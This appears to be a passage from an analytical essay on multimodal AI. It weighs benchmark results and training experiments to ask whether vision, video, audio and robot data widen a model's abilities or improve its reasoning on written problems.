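An agent that fills in forms can often work without vision, because the code of a web page usually names its buttons and fields, and many programs accept typed commands. But a scanned contract, a remote desktop or a drawing program may provide only pixels. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* explains that vision appeals to businesses because they may not need a custom connector for every program if a model can use the ordinary screen.

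OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores for overall computer use, for finding the right place on a screen, and for work done through typed commands.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Completes tasks on a computer | 65.7 | 72.6 | 70.2 | – |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, no tools | Finds where to click | 76.9 | 92.7 | – | 87.3 |
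| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works through typed commands | 37.3 | 57.9 | 52.6 | 44.5 |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score for finding things on a screen rose by 15.8 points and the score for typed commands rose by 20.6. The 6.9-point gain on OSWorld could come from either improvement, or from better planning.

Models have scored higher than humans on OSWorld-Verified, an older version of the test with 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. R&D World (2026) lists 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* gives the human score as 72.4%. If that score predates a July 2025 rebuild of the test, which fixed more than 300 faults in its tasks, the comparison favors the models.

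GPT-5.5 beat that human score on computer tasks but scored only 18.3% on *GestaltBench*, so using software evidently doesn't require human-like vision in general. Menus and icons have sharp edges, standard shapes and labels, and developers have good reason to train on huge numbers of them. GPT-6 Astra similarly scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro but 31.7% on grounding in *HumanSightBench*. The two tests differ in difficulty and scoring, but with a gap this large, skill with screens probably doesn't carry over fully to other images.

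None of these scores shows how much worse an agent would do on OSWorld without screenshots. To measure that, researchers could give one agent the same tasks three times: with screenshots alone, with page code and typed commands alone, and with both. Vision would probably matter little for renaming files and a great deal for checking whether a slide's text runs off the edge. For many office tasks, then, vision is valuable because it saves people the work of connecting software to the model, but text can provide the same ability.

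### Video and the prediction of movement

Veo 3, a video generator, can solve a maze, which suggests that models can reason in pictures. But a language model can be given the same maze as a grid of letters, so the video doesn't show that the reasoning requires pictures. A tangle of hand-drawn lines would be a better test, because a written description of it would be either very long or incomplete.

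Understanding movement does not necessarily require training on video. *MarrBench* gave models the frames of each clip as still images. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on motion and change, 64.6 points, and the average model did better on these tasks than on most other kinds.

Predicting what a camera will see depends more clearly on visual training. Tong and colleagues trained their model to predict the next view from four earlier frames and a movement written as ordinary text. They then used it to plan routes in recordings made by robots. The search considers 120 candidate sequences of eight moves. It works much like V-JEPA 2's, but compares the predicted final view with the goal as pictures instead of abstract representations. They scored each plan by how far it was from the route the robot took.

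The researchers tested whether this ability comes from navigation recordings or from broader training. They started with 50 billion tokens of navigation data and added 50 billion tokens of another kind of data, such as ordinary video, captioned images or plain text. Every addition improved the routes more than another 50 billion tokens of navigation data did, and ordinary video helped most.

In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. A share of 1%, or 2 billion tokens, worked nearly as well as any larger share. The model apparently learns most of what it needs about how views change from general training, and uses the navigation data mainly to learn what the commands mean. It also responded sensibly to commands unlike those in its training, such as "get out of the shadow!", though they give only examples of this,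 not a success rate.

They found much the same for questions about images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and 80 billion tokens of other data did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions. This was true whether the other data was video, captioned images or text. Variety may explain part of both results, since a model soon learns most of what it can from a narrow collection.

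This is real transfer between kinds of data, but mostly to visual tasks. The experiments didn't test whether learning to predict camera views helps a model follow a route described in words. Such a test would connect the experiments to the small gains in written navigation that Wu and colleagues found after training on still images.

### What sound adds

A transcript leaves out much of what a listener hears. Madaan and colleagues mention sarcasm, which people detect when someone's voice or face conflicts with their words. A mechanic can also hear a worn bearing that nobody has described. A text-only model can help in such cases only after someone describes the sound, and that person may not know which part of it matters.

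There is little evidence that training on audio improves reasoning in text. Neither of the two scaling studies that included sound (Khandelwal and colleagues; Aghajanyan and colleagues) showed that it helps a model predict text. Both measured loss, though, which can miss narrow gains in reasoning.

Asking a model the same questions aloud and in writing would show how much of its reasoning ability it keeps when the input is speech. A company's voice assistant may do worse than its flagship model simply because it runs on a faster model, so a fair test would give one model both the recording and an exact transcript, with the same time for each. To find out whether audio training had helped, researchers would also need to compare that model's results on the transcripts with those of a second model trained without audio.

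### From web data to robots

The navigation experiment is also the most direct measurement here of transfer from web data to robots. Even text and captioned images from the web improved the planned routes, but Tong and colleagues compared those routes with recordings and didn't have a robot drive them.

General models can now also handle objects in robot tests. In *ManipScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts (77%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58 (24%). The table gives success rates on six of the tasks, with five attempts at each, so a single attempt changes a rate by 20 percentage points.

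| Task | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a trophy | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Put a toy car in a plastic box | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Put a phone to the right of a laptop | 80 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Put a card to the right of a scanner | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Move a can to a coaster | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lift a pot onto a pad | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

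These results weaken the claim that models built around language can't act in the physical world at all, but they provide less evidence about why Astra succeeds. OpenAI hasn't published what data it used, so some of the skill could come from robot recordings. How much the model itself has to do also depends on the software around it. If ready-made routines do the grasping, the model only has to choose an object and a destination, and a list of objects with their coordinates might work as well as a camera. Running the same tasks with such a list in place of images would show how much the images contribute.

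A robot's success on prepared tasks is also far from general competence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, though self-driving cars are the notable exception.

### More abilities, or better reasoning?

We can sort these abilities by testing models on problems stated entirely in words. Training on another modality widens what a model can do if it can then accept or produce a new kind of data, and it improves the model's reasoning if the model also does better on written problems. The table includes two results from the earlier training experiments because they are the main candidates for improved reasoning.

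| Ability | Could text replace the other medium? | Effect on written problems | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting photographs and charts | Partly, if someone describes them | None found on general language tests | Wider abilities |
| Marking exact outlines | Hardly ever | Not tested | Wider abilities |
| Operating software by sight | Often, through code and commands | Not tested | Wider abilities |
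| Predicting what a camera will see | No | Not tested | Wider abilities |
| Hearing tone and other sounds | Only partly | No reliable effect of audio on text loss | Wider abilities |
| Handling objects | Perhaps, with a list of positions | Not tested | Wider abilities |
| Written planning and navigation | Yes, the problems are already text | Small gains from training on real images | Better reasoning |
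| Finding items in long texts | Yes, the problems are already text | Gains, though noisy text also produces many of them | Better reasoning |

Researchers have never properly tested most of the first group on written problems, so some of those abilities might belong in both groups. Video prediction is the most plausible candidate, because a model that can predict how a scene will change has learned something it would also need for written problems about movement.

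Researchers can easily put an ability in the wrong group when they test it with pictures. Enlarging the photograph led Qwen3.8 to count four stripes instead of three by giving it tokens that were easier to count, without making it better at counting. Higher scores on charts and diagrams may likewise come from better visual perception alone. Researchers can check this by giving the model the same chart as a table of numbers and seeing whether it still does better than before.
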